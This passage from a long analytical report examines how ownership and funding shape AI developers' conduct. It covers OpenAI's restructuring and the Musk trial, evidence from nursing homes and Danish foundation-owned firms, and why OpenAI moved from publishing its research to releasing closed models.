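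Opinions differ on how much the foundation's remaining control matters. The legal scholars Murray and Andhov think the foundation controls OpenAI "in form", but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charity among its shareholders. They reported in May 2026 that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the end of the year, at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. In early December it was still private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly results were well below internal targets.

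A stock market listing would not expose OpenAI to the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales described, because a bidder could buy most of the stock and still be unable to replace the board. But it would make the financial cost of a cautious decision much more visible. Employees now have to wait for an occasional sale to learn what their shares are worth. After a listing, they could see the price fall on the day the foundation stopped a release.

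### Did the charity gain or lose?

The foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. According to EconoTimes, about $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The rights probably correspond to the extra ownership that OpenAI promised the foundation if the company reached a certain valuation. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, described this promise in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) and called the foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever.

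He argued that the new structure gives the nonprofit a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the old one, the nonprofit might have had to wait many years for investors to reach their caps, and if they never did, it would have received nothing from returns above those caps.

But the foundation also gave up its claim to almost everything OpenAI might earn beyond the caps. Suppose that all the investors and employees together could have received at most $1 trillion under the old terms, and that the nonprofit got only what was left. Suppose also that the foundation now keeps a 26% stake. The $1 trillion limit is invented, but it shows how the two arrangements differ:

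| Total profits paid to owners | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the foundation gains from the exchange unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.35 trillion. A higher cap would raise that figure. The exchange was therefore probably good for the foundation if OpenAI becomes a very successful but otherwise normal company, but if OpenAI builds AI that does most of the world's valuable work, the foundation gave away most of the proceeds. OpenAI designed the cap for that outcome, and its stated mission is to bring it about.

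The foundation has so far spent very little of its wealth. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its year-end holdings. Nearly all of it went to 208 American nonprofits in one round of grants, for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes the round as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment at that point.

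The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the foundation had held its new stock for only two months by the end of the year and the stock is not cash. The foundation could presumably sell some, as OpenAI's employees have, but each sale would reduce its claim on future profits. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, and public charities are exempt from the rule that American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion.

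An advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta recommended that OpenAI give its nonprofit significantly more resources and consult communities about how AI affects them. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the foundation planned to expand its giving to a headline figure of $1 billion, which would be about 25 times the 2025 total but only 0.6% of its holdings.

Other charities worry about who will decide where the money goes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI had also subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring. The foundation would partly address Aguilar's concern if it gave more money to groups willing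 to criticise the company.

### What the Musk trial revealed

Musk's lawsuit produced the most detailed public evidence about why OpenAI changed. The suit failed because it was filed too late, which left open whether the change betrayed OpenAI's mission. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that the nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

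Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he had stopped donating in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said this investment had removed the cap on profits, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI did not replace capped returns with ordinary shares until 2025.

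The two sides gave incompatible accounts of OpenAI's early years. Musk testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to make it part of his car company, Tesla. In both accounts, a plan to make OpenAI commercial existed before Musk left. If Musk wanted a fair share of the equity, he objected to how it would be divided, and not only to the company being for-profit.

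The most awkward document for OpenAI was a journal Brockman kept at the time, in which he described setting up a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt". This shows that at least one founder saw an ethical problem in advance. It is less clear whether he was worried about abandoning a charity or about treating a co-founder badly, and the entry doesn't show why he eventually went ahead.

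In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawyers told jurors that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into an $800 billion business, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports. One of them compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's donations came with no conditions, and that the company restructured because it could not otherwise compete with Google DeepMind.

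Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun" message or contract in the evidence to settle the argument after two weeks of testimony. Musk also founded xAI, a commercial rival of OpenAI, and each side had an interest in describing the other as greedy.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The appeal will be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said there was substantial evidence for this one. She also said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Murray and Andhov expect the court to consider only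 a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won on that point, another court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind, by contrast, got the money it needed from Google, which bought the London laboratory in 2014 and paid for its research through years of losses. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £477 million for 2019, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The laboratory did not have to find outside investors or earn enough revenue to cover its costs.

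DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get some control back. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, among other things, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

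Scarce staff have much more power when they want something a wealthy company also wants than when they want independence from wealthy companies. OpenAI's employees had an offer from Microsoft within days. DeepMind's researchers were just as scarce and could also have threatened to leave, but they would have needed someone else to pay for their computers, and a backer rich enough to do that would probably have wanted control too. There is a similar asymmetry in Hart and Zingales's model, where a bidder profits from making a clean company dirty but loses money by making a dirty one clean.

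### Why OpenAI changed

OpenAI's leaders may have come to care more about money or power, but the company's conduct is poor evidence of this, because the theory of amoral drift doesn't require motives to change. In Hart and Zingales's model, the shareholders have the same values before and after the takeover, and the company becomes dirty anyway. The trial did add some evidence that the founders' motives were mixed from the beginning.

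The cost of computing explains the timing of OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary, Microsoft's influence over OpenAI and the terms that investors demanded in 2024. It also explains why developers with different founders ended up in similar positions. No developer has kept up with the leading models on donations alone. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and still raised billions from Google and Amazon, and DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google.

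The cost of computing made a commercial structure necessary only because OpenAI's leaders wanted it to remain a leading AI developer. They could have kept the nonprofit and worked on smaller models, safety research or tests of other developers' systems. When OpenAI's lawyers said that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, they assumed that it had to compete. OpenAI's leaders probably thought it was better for them to lead than for their rivals to, so the explanation based on cost also depends on their view of those rivals.

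Personal conflict seems to have affected the timing of events and who was in charge more than OpenAI's general direction. When Musk stopped giving money, OpenAI lost a major donor as its costs were rising. But his $38 million was small compared with the $13 billion that later came from Microsoft, and Musk would have had trouble covering all the costs through donations even if he had stayed on good terms with OpenAI. The breakdown of trust in 2023 explains why the board dismissed Altman, but the employees' shares and Microsoft's offer had more to do with why the dismissal failed.

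The need for capital is the best-supported of these explanations, provided that it includes the decision to race. It is harder to separate from the others because no frontier developer has received enough unconditional money at the start to prevent investors from ever having bargaining power.

### Paying for AI on other terms

If what investors and employees receive in return changes a developer's aims, the developer could try offering them something else. The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more shares after, say, three years if the company has met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it has not. Someone would have to measure safety, however, and a board that had already drifted from the company's original aims could set easy targets, so the chapter suggests an outside referee modelled on Anthropic's trust. Timing is harder to fix, because a researcher's work might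 cause a disaster long after the shares had been paid out, and few people would accept a job that made them wait decades for their pay.

A developer could also raise money by issuing bonds. With one kind, it doesn't have to repay lenders if it meets its social goals. With another, lenders accept a low interest rate, and their loan turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, including those of employees and investors who pressed for the change.

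OpenAI's 2024 funding did almost the opposite. Its investors could turn their money into debt if the company kept its old structure, which penalized it for not changing. They could insist on those terms because OpenAI needed billions of dollars and few people would lend that much at a loss for the sake of a mission. Private companies also can't sell such bonds to the general public, many of whom Hart and Zingales would expect to care about more than money, though Anthropic could try now that it is listed.

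## What other industries show about ownership and conduct

OpenAI's owners, products and rivals all changed over the same few years, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. Ownership is easier to study in nursing homes, because the United States has thousands that do similar work under different owners, and investment firms have bought well over a thousand of them on known dates. Denmark has hundreds of companies whose controlling owners are nonprofit foundations. Both groups are large enough for researchers to test whether ownership affects conduct, although neither faces the costs or dangers of building advanced AI.

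### Contract failure

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the leading economic theory of nonprofit business in 1980. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) explains that, in Hansmann's theory, some buyers can't easily judge or bargain over what they are buying, a problem he called "contract failure". For example, a patient in an emergency can't shop around for a hospital.

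Suppose a nursing home could save $300,000 a year by employing fewer staff at night, and no resident's family would notice. The owner of a for-profit home could keep the money. A nonprofit can't distribute it to anyone, so its managers have less reason to make the cut. Families who understand this may choose the nonprofit even though they can't judge the care.

Nonprofits are banned from distributing profit, but their managers could still gain from cheating by spending the savings on higher salaries for themselves. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and that it is a mistake to compare what their managers gain from cheating. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract-failure theory applies to donors but confuses matters when applied to customers. Donors have particular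 trouble checking what they pay for because other people receive it.

AI safety fits only part of Hansmann's theory. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, which is the kind of hidden quality Hansmann described, but much of the harm from poor testing would fall on other people. A ban on distributing profit weakens the motive to skimp on testing, no matter who would be harmed. But customers have little reason to pay extra for the safety of strangers, so a careful nonprofit might not win any extra business. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect a nonprofit developer to be safer, but much less reason to expect it to keep up with its competitors.

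The ban also doesn't cover the investors in OpenAI or Anthropic, who can take profits. Hwang and Lund still class Anthropic as a "nonprofit enterprise", along with the Danish brewer Carlsberg, because they count any business that a nonprofit or charitable trust controls. They think contract failure can't explain such companies, since drinkers can judge the quality of beer themselves. In their theory, a shared purpose serves some of the functions that shareholders usually serve, by giving managers a direction, motivating employees, and giving employees and others a standard to hold managers to.

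On this theory, a mission could improve an AI company's conduct even while investors take profits, but that depends on what its employees choose to enforce. In 2023, OpenAI's staff opposed the board that was supposed to guard the company's mission.

### Nonprofit and for-profit care

Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies, which HealthDay's *Review Compares Quality of Care at Nursing Homes* dates to between 1965 and 2003. In 40 of them, every statistically significant measure of quality favoured nonprofit homes. In three, every such measure favoured for-profit homes, and the other 39 had less clear results. Comondore and colleagues also combined the figures for four outcomes:

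| Outcome | Ratio, nonprofit to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Failings found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four ratios favour nonprofits, but the last two intervals include 1, so those differences could be due to chance. The two clearer results are consistent with each other, because staff can prevent many pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by staying in one position too long, by moving residents. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, which examines whether this research justifies a change in policy, reports that three systematic reviews have concluded that for-profit homes provide poorer care.

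Research from other countries mostly agrees. In Australia, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death in cities and a 17% higher risk in inner regional areas. But they were no more likely to have emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays. In England, *Resident funding and care home quality* found that homes run by local councils or charities were more likely than for-profit ones to be rated Good or Outstanding.

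This evidence doesn't prove that the profit motive causes worse care. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, compared more than 10,000 homes and found lower quality at for-profit ones in five of six categories. But the for-profit homes also charged about 10% less, so the price difference may explain some of the quality difference. According to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*, American nonprofits are also exempt from certain taxes and may receive donations. They might therefore be able to afford more nurses even if their managers cared no more about residents than managers of for-profit homes do.

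The evidence on hospitals is less direct. PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that similar reviews found higher costs at for-profit hospitals, which is a different problem from hidden danger. Even for nursing homes, Comondore and colleagues warn that their result is an average and that many other factors may matter at any particular home.

### When private equity buys a nursing home

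Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them in 128 deals. The study followed 4.2 million patients who had short stays under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

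Simply comparing death rates at nursing homes owned by private equity firms with those at other homes could mislead, because the firms choose which homes to buy and might prefer homes that were already different. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared each home before and after its purchase, and used homes that didn't change owners to account for wider trends. They found no sign that the purchased homes had been getting worse beforehand.

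After a purchase, homes also began admitting healthier patients on average, which could hide a decline in care. To account for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on patients' tendency to choose a nearby home, typically less than five miles away. Living closer to a private equity home made a patient more likely to go there but was unrelated to the health risks the researchers could observe. If distance was also unrelated to the risks they could not observe, differences in death rates between patients who lived nearer and those who lived farther away are due to the homes and not the patients.

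Without this correction, private equity ownership raised deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate. With the correction, the increase was 11%. The first estimate implies an average death rate of roughly 15%, so an 11% increase would mean between one and two extra deaths for every 100 patients.

Staffing probably explains part of the increase in deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the day-to-day care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do the more medical work, and seem to have maintained quality for the sickest patients. Lower-risk patients accounted for the increase. Meanwhile, the homes' interest payments more than tripled.

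All of these homes were already for-profit before they were bought. The purchases changed who owned them and how strongly the owner pushed for financial returns. This is relevant to AI because nearly all the leading developers are companies. The study suggests that two for-profit developers could behave very differently if one answered to a patient founder and the other to investors who needed a quick return.

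Gupta and colleagues don't claim that every purchase is harmful. Some patients did slightly better, and the method can't show what would happen at the kinds of homes that private equity firms avoid. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio, by Huang and Bowblis, found little evidence of worse care, though it did not examine deaths. *Care or Profit?*, a 2025 review by Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, found only 12 American studies that met its standards.

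Changing a company's owner may not be the only way to improve its conduct. The average American nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, and Gupta and colleagues think homes owned by private equity would probably behave better if payments rewarded good outcomes for patients. The equivalent for AI would be liability or regulation that made a careless release expensive, whoever owned the developer.

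### Companies that belong to foundations

In Denmark, a founder can permanently give a controlling stake in a company to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that usually aims to preserve the company and uses the company's dividends to pay for research or other good causes. The foundation can control the company without owning most of its shares. In 2016, the Novo Nordisk Foundation had 24.9% of the drug maker's shares and 75.1% of the votes, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The OpenAI Foundation also has more power over its company than its stake alone would give it.

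Danish foundations also answer to a state regulator. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, explains that the Foundation Authority must approve changes to a foundation's charter, can send in an outside auditor and can replace the board, though it rarely does. It can't intervene in ordinary business decisions.

Foundation-owned companies last a long time. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with other Danish firms and estimated that 30% survive past the age of 40, against 10% of the others. This comparison favours the foundation-owned companies, because founders often transfer their shares to a foundation some 30 years after starting the company, and a company that fails before then never becomes foundation-owned. But among companies that reached the age of 30, the foundation-owned ones were still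 much less likely to have disappeared by the age of 60 (30%, compared with 80% of the rest).

The evidence for a longer time horizon is weaker. Foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, and other companies scored 0.46. Foundation-owned companies did rely less on debt and replace their managers less often, but their chance of closing or being sold did not differ significantly from that of family-owned companies of the same size and profitability. An owner's stability may therefore matter more than its charitable status, in which case a founder who kept control of an AI company might show some of the same patience.

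Patient owners could make an AI developer more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, firms held back to protect their future profits, so an owner who cared more about the distant future would have more to protect. But most industrial foundations exist partly to keep their company going, and such an owner might resist a shutdown that the public needed.

Economists have often predicted that foundation-owned companies would be inefficient, because nobody on the foundation's board gets richer when the company does well. Studies of profitability don't bear this out:

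| Companies compared | Years | Profitability of foundation-owned companies |
|---|---|---|
| Large Danish companies | 1982–92 | No significant difference |
| Companies listed in Copenhagen | 1996–99 | About the same |
| Danish and Swedish companies against listed Nordic ones | 2003–09 | Higher if listed, lower if unlisted |
| All Danish companies | 2000–12 | Lower overall; higher among large companies |
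| 296 listed companies worldwide | 2001–20 | Higher |

Thomsen reviewed the first four comparisons. The last comes from *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), which found that foundation-owned companies had returns on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than similar companies. As contract failure would predict, the advantage was greater in the life sciences, where buyers find quality hard to judge. The study also found that unlisted foundation-owned companies were more profitable than listed ones, the opposite of what the earlier Nordic figures suggest.

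Founders may choose foundation ownership for companies that are already strong. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, which is further ahead than any founder can see. This is reasonable, but their sample starts in 2001, so it leaves out any foundation-owned company that failed before then. Thomsen and colleagues accept that causation could run partly in the other direction, with patient founders choosing foundations.

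Foundations of this kind also paid for much of the research. Thomsen and his co-authors later corrected their survival paper to add that nine such foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, had funded the project under an agreement that guaranteed scientific freedom.

Profit and survival reveal little about how a company treats outsiders. Schroeder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* uses a more direct measure, the environmental and social ratings of listed companies in 28 countries. Although foundations have a legal duty to something other than profit, the companies they owned scored only "no worse" than similar investor-owned ones. They did score higher than similar family companies.

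PBCs may not behave like foundation-owned companies. Schroeder and Thomsen distinguish the two because a foundation's charter is legally binding. PBC directors have legal duties too, but shareholders can vote to drop the status. In Denmark, a founder can't take back the shares given to a foundation, and a regulator enforces the charter. A convincing test of whether PBC status changes conduct would follow companies before and after they adopted it and compare them with similar companies that didn't, much as Gupta and colleagues did with nursing homes. It would also need to measure costly decisions, such as delaying a product, and not only what the companies publish about their missions.

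### Should AI developers become nonprofits?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose converting the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit organisations with a social purpose and collective ownership. They are post-growth researchers, who think wealthy countries should stop pursuing economic growth. They argue that competition for profit and market dominance drives AI companies into an arms race, and that not-for-profit and democratically owned businesses are more likely to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems. They cite two works for the second claim but do not test it themselves.

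The research on care gives their argument some support. Nursing homes and AI developers both sell something whose dangers buyers can't easily see, and both can save money by neglecting those dangers. Gupta and colleagues' results make it hard to dismiss the worry that pressure from owners can lead to deaths.

A nonprofit AI developer would be harder to fund than a nonprofit nursing home. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from earnings, whereas the leading AI developers have grown on investors' money. Thomsen notes that foundations are often reluctant to dilute their control and that institutional investors have refused to buy new shares with few votes. Anthropic's public offering shows that some investors will now buy such shares. But those investors still expect profits, so selling them shares would bring back the pressure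 the proposal is meant to remove.

The Danish results also come from companies whose founders wanted a foundation. Thomsen and colleagues' "best guess" is that forcing the structure on other companies would be problematic, and they recommend letting owners choose it. Their data include nothing close to a compulsory conversion of AI developers.

Competition may also work differently in AI than in nursing homes. A nursing home that hires more night staff doesn't risk losing the whole industry to a rival. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, whom Gupta and colleagues cite, found that private equity ownership increased the availability of nurses in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones, but in most of the AI race models, adding competitors made disaster more likely. Even a nonprofit developer could neglect safety if it feared losing to its rivals.

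The possibility of catastrophe weakens the comparison further. Gupta and colleagues could detect an 11% increase in deaths because they had millions of patients to study, but nobody can measure a developer's rate of global disasters that way. Averages also matter less when one organisation can harm everyone. Improvements at nine of ten nursing homes make most residents safer, but one AI developer might still cause a global disaster even if the other nine become more careful.

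Collective ownership raises a separate problem. O'Neill and colleagues mention worker cooperatives, which are businesses owned and run by their employees. Unless its rules forbid it, a cooperative can share its surplus among its members, who would then have the same financial reason to oppose a costly delay as employees with shares. O'Neill and colleagues also recognise that everyone has a stake in AI, not only the people who work on it, and see this as a strong argument for nationalising AI development or moving it into an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

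Evidence about nonprofits doesn't settle whether an international or a national laboratory would work. An international laboratory could reduce the danger by bringing rivals together, even if its staff were no more public-spirited than those at other laboratories. A national laboratory would have no shareholders to satisfy, but it would still have foreign rivals, and a government may fear a rival country's success much more than a company fears a competitor's.

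## Why developers publish or withhold models and research

A developer that fears losing to its rivals has to decide how much of its work to let them see. In the 2020 survey of AGI projects, universities released code about twice as often as private companies. But OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all changed their policies on openness, and the reasons their leaders gave, in public and in private emails, don't fit a simple rule that developers share when they want knowledge and keep secrets when they want money.

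### How each aim can lead to openness or secrecy

A company that wants profit has an obvious reason for secrecy, because it earns less from an idea that rivals can copy. Bostrom described several ways in which it can still gain by giving ideas away:

- Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a company that lets them publish can hire better ones. The most capable young researchers have the most to gain from showing what they can do.
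- A company that does original research of its own gets better at understanding and using what others discover.
- Copying takes time, so whoever had the idea keeps a head start even after publishing it.
- The company may own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that invents a way to reach its own buried ore will profit from the ore even if other mines copy the method.

Google gives away TensorFlow, a set of tools for building AI. TensorFlow works especially well with Google's own AI chips, which Google rents out, so the free software brings in paying customers. Foster calls this kind of calculation "strategic market openness". The term also covers giving away a small or old model to attract buyers for a better one, and giving away a good model so that other companies build their products around it.

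Two companies that both want only profit can therefore make opposite choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company's model is far better than any free one. The company could earn $10 billion a year by selling access, while opening the model would be worth $1 billion through recruitment, sales of other products and damage to rivals, so it keeps the model closed. A second company has a model only slightly better than a free one. It could earn $100 million by selling access, but opening the model would be worth $500 million, so it gives the model away.

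Scientists publish for credit, and many also think they have a duty to share their work. But a scientist who wants to be first may hide unfinished work from other laboratories, and one who wants a patent may have to keep the work secret.

People who want to benefit humanity disagree about whether AI models should be open. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave both sides of the argument in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He said openness prevents a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology, but he thought it would be obviously irresponsible to open-source a model that could, for example, set up and run a biological laboratory by itself.

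In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain why deciding whether to open-source is harder for AI than for ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in an open program, volunteers can usually fix it. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards or train it to do new and dangerous things, and the developer can't take the weights back. For the riskiest models, Seger and colleagues recommend alternatives such as releasing gradually larger versions or giving selected researchers supervised access.

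A government may want models to be free so that it can spread its influence or avoid depending on foreign companies. A research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates released Falcon, a model that is particularly good at Arabic. A government that favors free models might still keep one secret if it had military uses. China has proposed export controls on some AI technology while its companies give models away.

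### Bostrom's argument about what to share

Bostrom judges openness by what a rival can do with the information. Code and scientific results help a rival build the same system. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will have made similar progress when one is about to build extremely advanced AI.

A close race takes away the leader's ability to pause. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six months of extra work to make it controllable after everything else is finished. A leader that is nine months ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is two months ahead can't. If many rivals are close behind, at least one of them will probably go ahead without the extra work. The leader also loses the option of using a safe design that performs worse. If safe AI ran a hundred times slower than unsafe AI, only a developer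 with a large lead could use it without falling behind.

Publishing safety methods helps a rival make its system less dangerous without necessarily helping it finish sooner, and it lets outsiders look for mistakes. Bostrom thought developers could deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, since they get much clearer feedback when a system fails to do something useful. Outsiders may also care more about safety, because they share in the benefits of a safe system but don't profit from a fast one.

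Openness about goals can lower enmity, the term in Armstrong and colleagues' race model for how much developers would mind a rival winning. A developer that believes the winner will share the benefits has less reason to hurry. Bostrom was less sure about openness about capabilities, which helps governments and the public prepare but may also intensify the race.

Developers often can't separate safety methods from capabilities as cleanly as this argument requires. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published, as safety research, an early version of a technique that trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. According to Kahn (2023), in a Fortune article on the release of GPT-4, the same kind of training later helped to make ChatGPT so engaging. Bostrom's condition was that openness about safety is good if it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness, and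 this technique shows how hard that can be to achieve.

Others object that Bostrom worried too little about concentrated power. Elon Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agreed that openness made it less likely that a small group would take all the benefits, but he doubted that many competing AIs would keep each other in check. They might all share the same flaw if their developers had used the same code. He also thought that some future technology might make attack much easier than defence, and that the world would then be safer if fewer independent groups could use it. People who expect the worst harm to come from a powerful company or government will weigh these arguments differently from people who expect it to come from an accident or a terrorist.

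Since Bostrom wrote, the computing needed to train a leading model has become so expensive that free code doesn't bring most developers close to the leaders. His case against openness is therefore strongest for the leader's weights, because releasing them would give rivals the result of that spending. It is much weaker for a model no better than those people can already download.

Bostrom considered an apparently easy compromise, in which a developer is open while AI is weak and becomes more closed as AI becomes dangerous. Sharing early discoveries does little harm, because most would spread anyway. But rivals know that the developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, so its early openness doesn't assure them of a share in the final result. OpenAI's founders had privately discussed such a plan within a month of announcing their laboratory.

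### OpenAI: from a promise to publish to closed models

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. Its stated reasons were that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and that a nonprofit could build value for everyone rather than for shareholders.

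Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. In the discussion that followed, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the records of Musk's lawsuit.

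OpenAI (2024) quoted the same email to show that Musk had never expected OpenAI to open-source AGI, but its main text ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. In January 2016 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders, but it was competing with Google for researchers, so it had the same reason to publish as a company would.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in 2026 that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's 2015 public announcement supports him on that narrow point, since it encouraged researchers to publish but made no guarantee. However, people who read it at the time had no way to know that the founders already expected to share less later.

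OpenAI also kept work from a competitor while it was still only a nonprofit. In an early description of its mission, OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", though it expected to eventually create formal procedures for keeping some information private. Around the same time, it was building a system to play the video game Dota 2. Greg Brockman testified in 2026 that DeepMind was working on something similar with another game but "had nothing" yet, and Lawler and Lopatto report that this contributed to OpenAI's decision not to open-source the technology. Although the motive for secrecy was competition, the founders may have thought that beating DeepMind was good for humanity and so not a private benefit.

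The next change looks more like caution. In February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released a much smaller version and then larger ones over the next nine months, which gave it time to look for misuse. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI found no malicious use of the released versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It released the full weights that November.

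OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after creating a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and receiving a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. This suggests that it had not withheld the model to make money, since that motive should have led it to guard GPT-2 more closely after either event. However, the model had little commercial value left by then because, as OpenAI acknowledged in its final announcement, others had released larger language models since August.

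OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the next model in the series. It began selling access in 2020 and gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, most people couldn't run a model that large, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. All three are plausible and favoured the same decision, so the decision can't show which mattered most.

On 1 October 2022, in a private email that Willison (2026) reproduces, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release an open model about as capable as GPT-3 "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI was known for its open models. Altman thought a release would discourage others from opening similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". GPT-3 was then more than two years old, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which the release would have protected from competition.

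His colleagues discussed openness in similar terms. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a text in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior executive, wanted to set standards for a growing community of programmers, reach as many people as possible and reduce competition. She also said that rushing out a model because Stability was about to release one did not fit her motives at all. She seems to have had both humanitarian and commercial reasons for the same release.

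OpenAI did not release that model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons for the omissions. Sutskever told Kahn that the main reason was competition and that safety would become a reason later, when models were more capable. He said much the same at Stanford the following month. His account is strong evidence because safety would have been the more flattering explanation.

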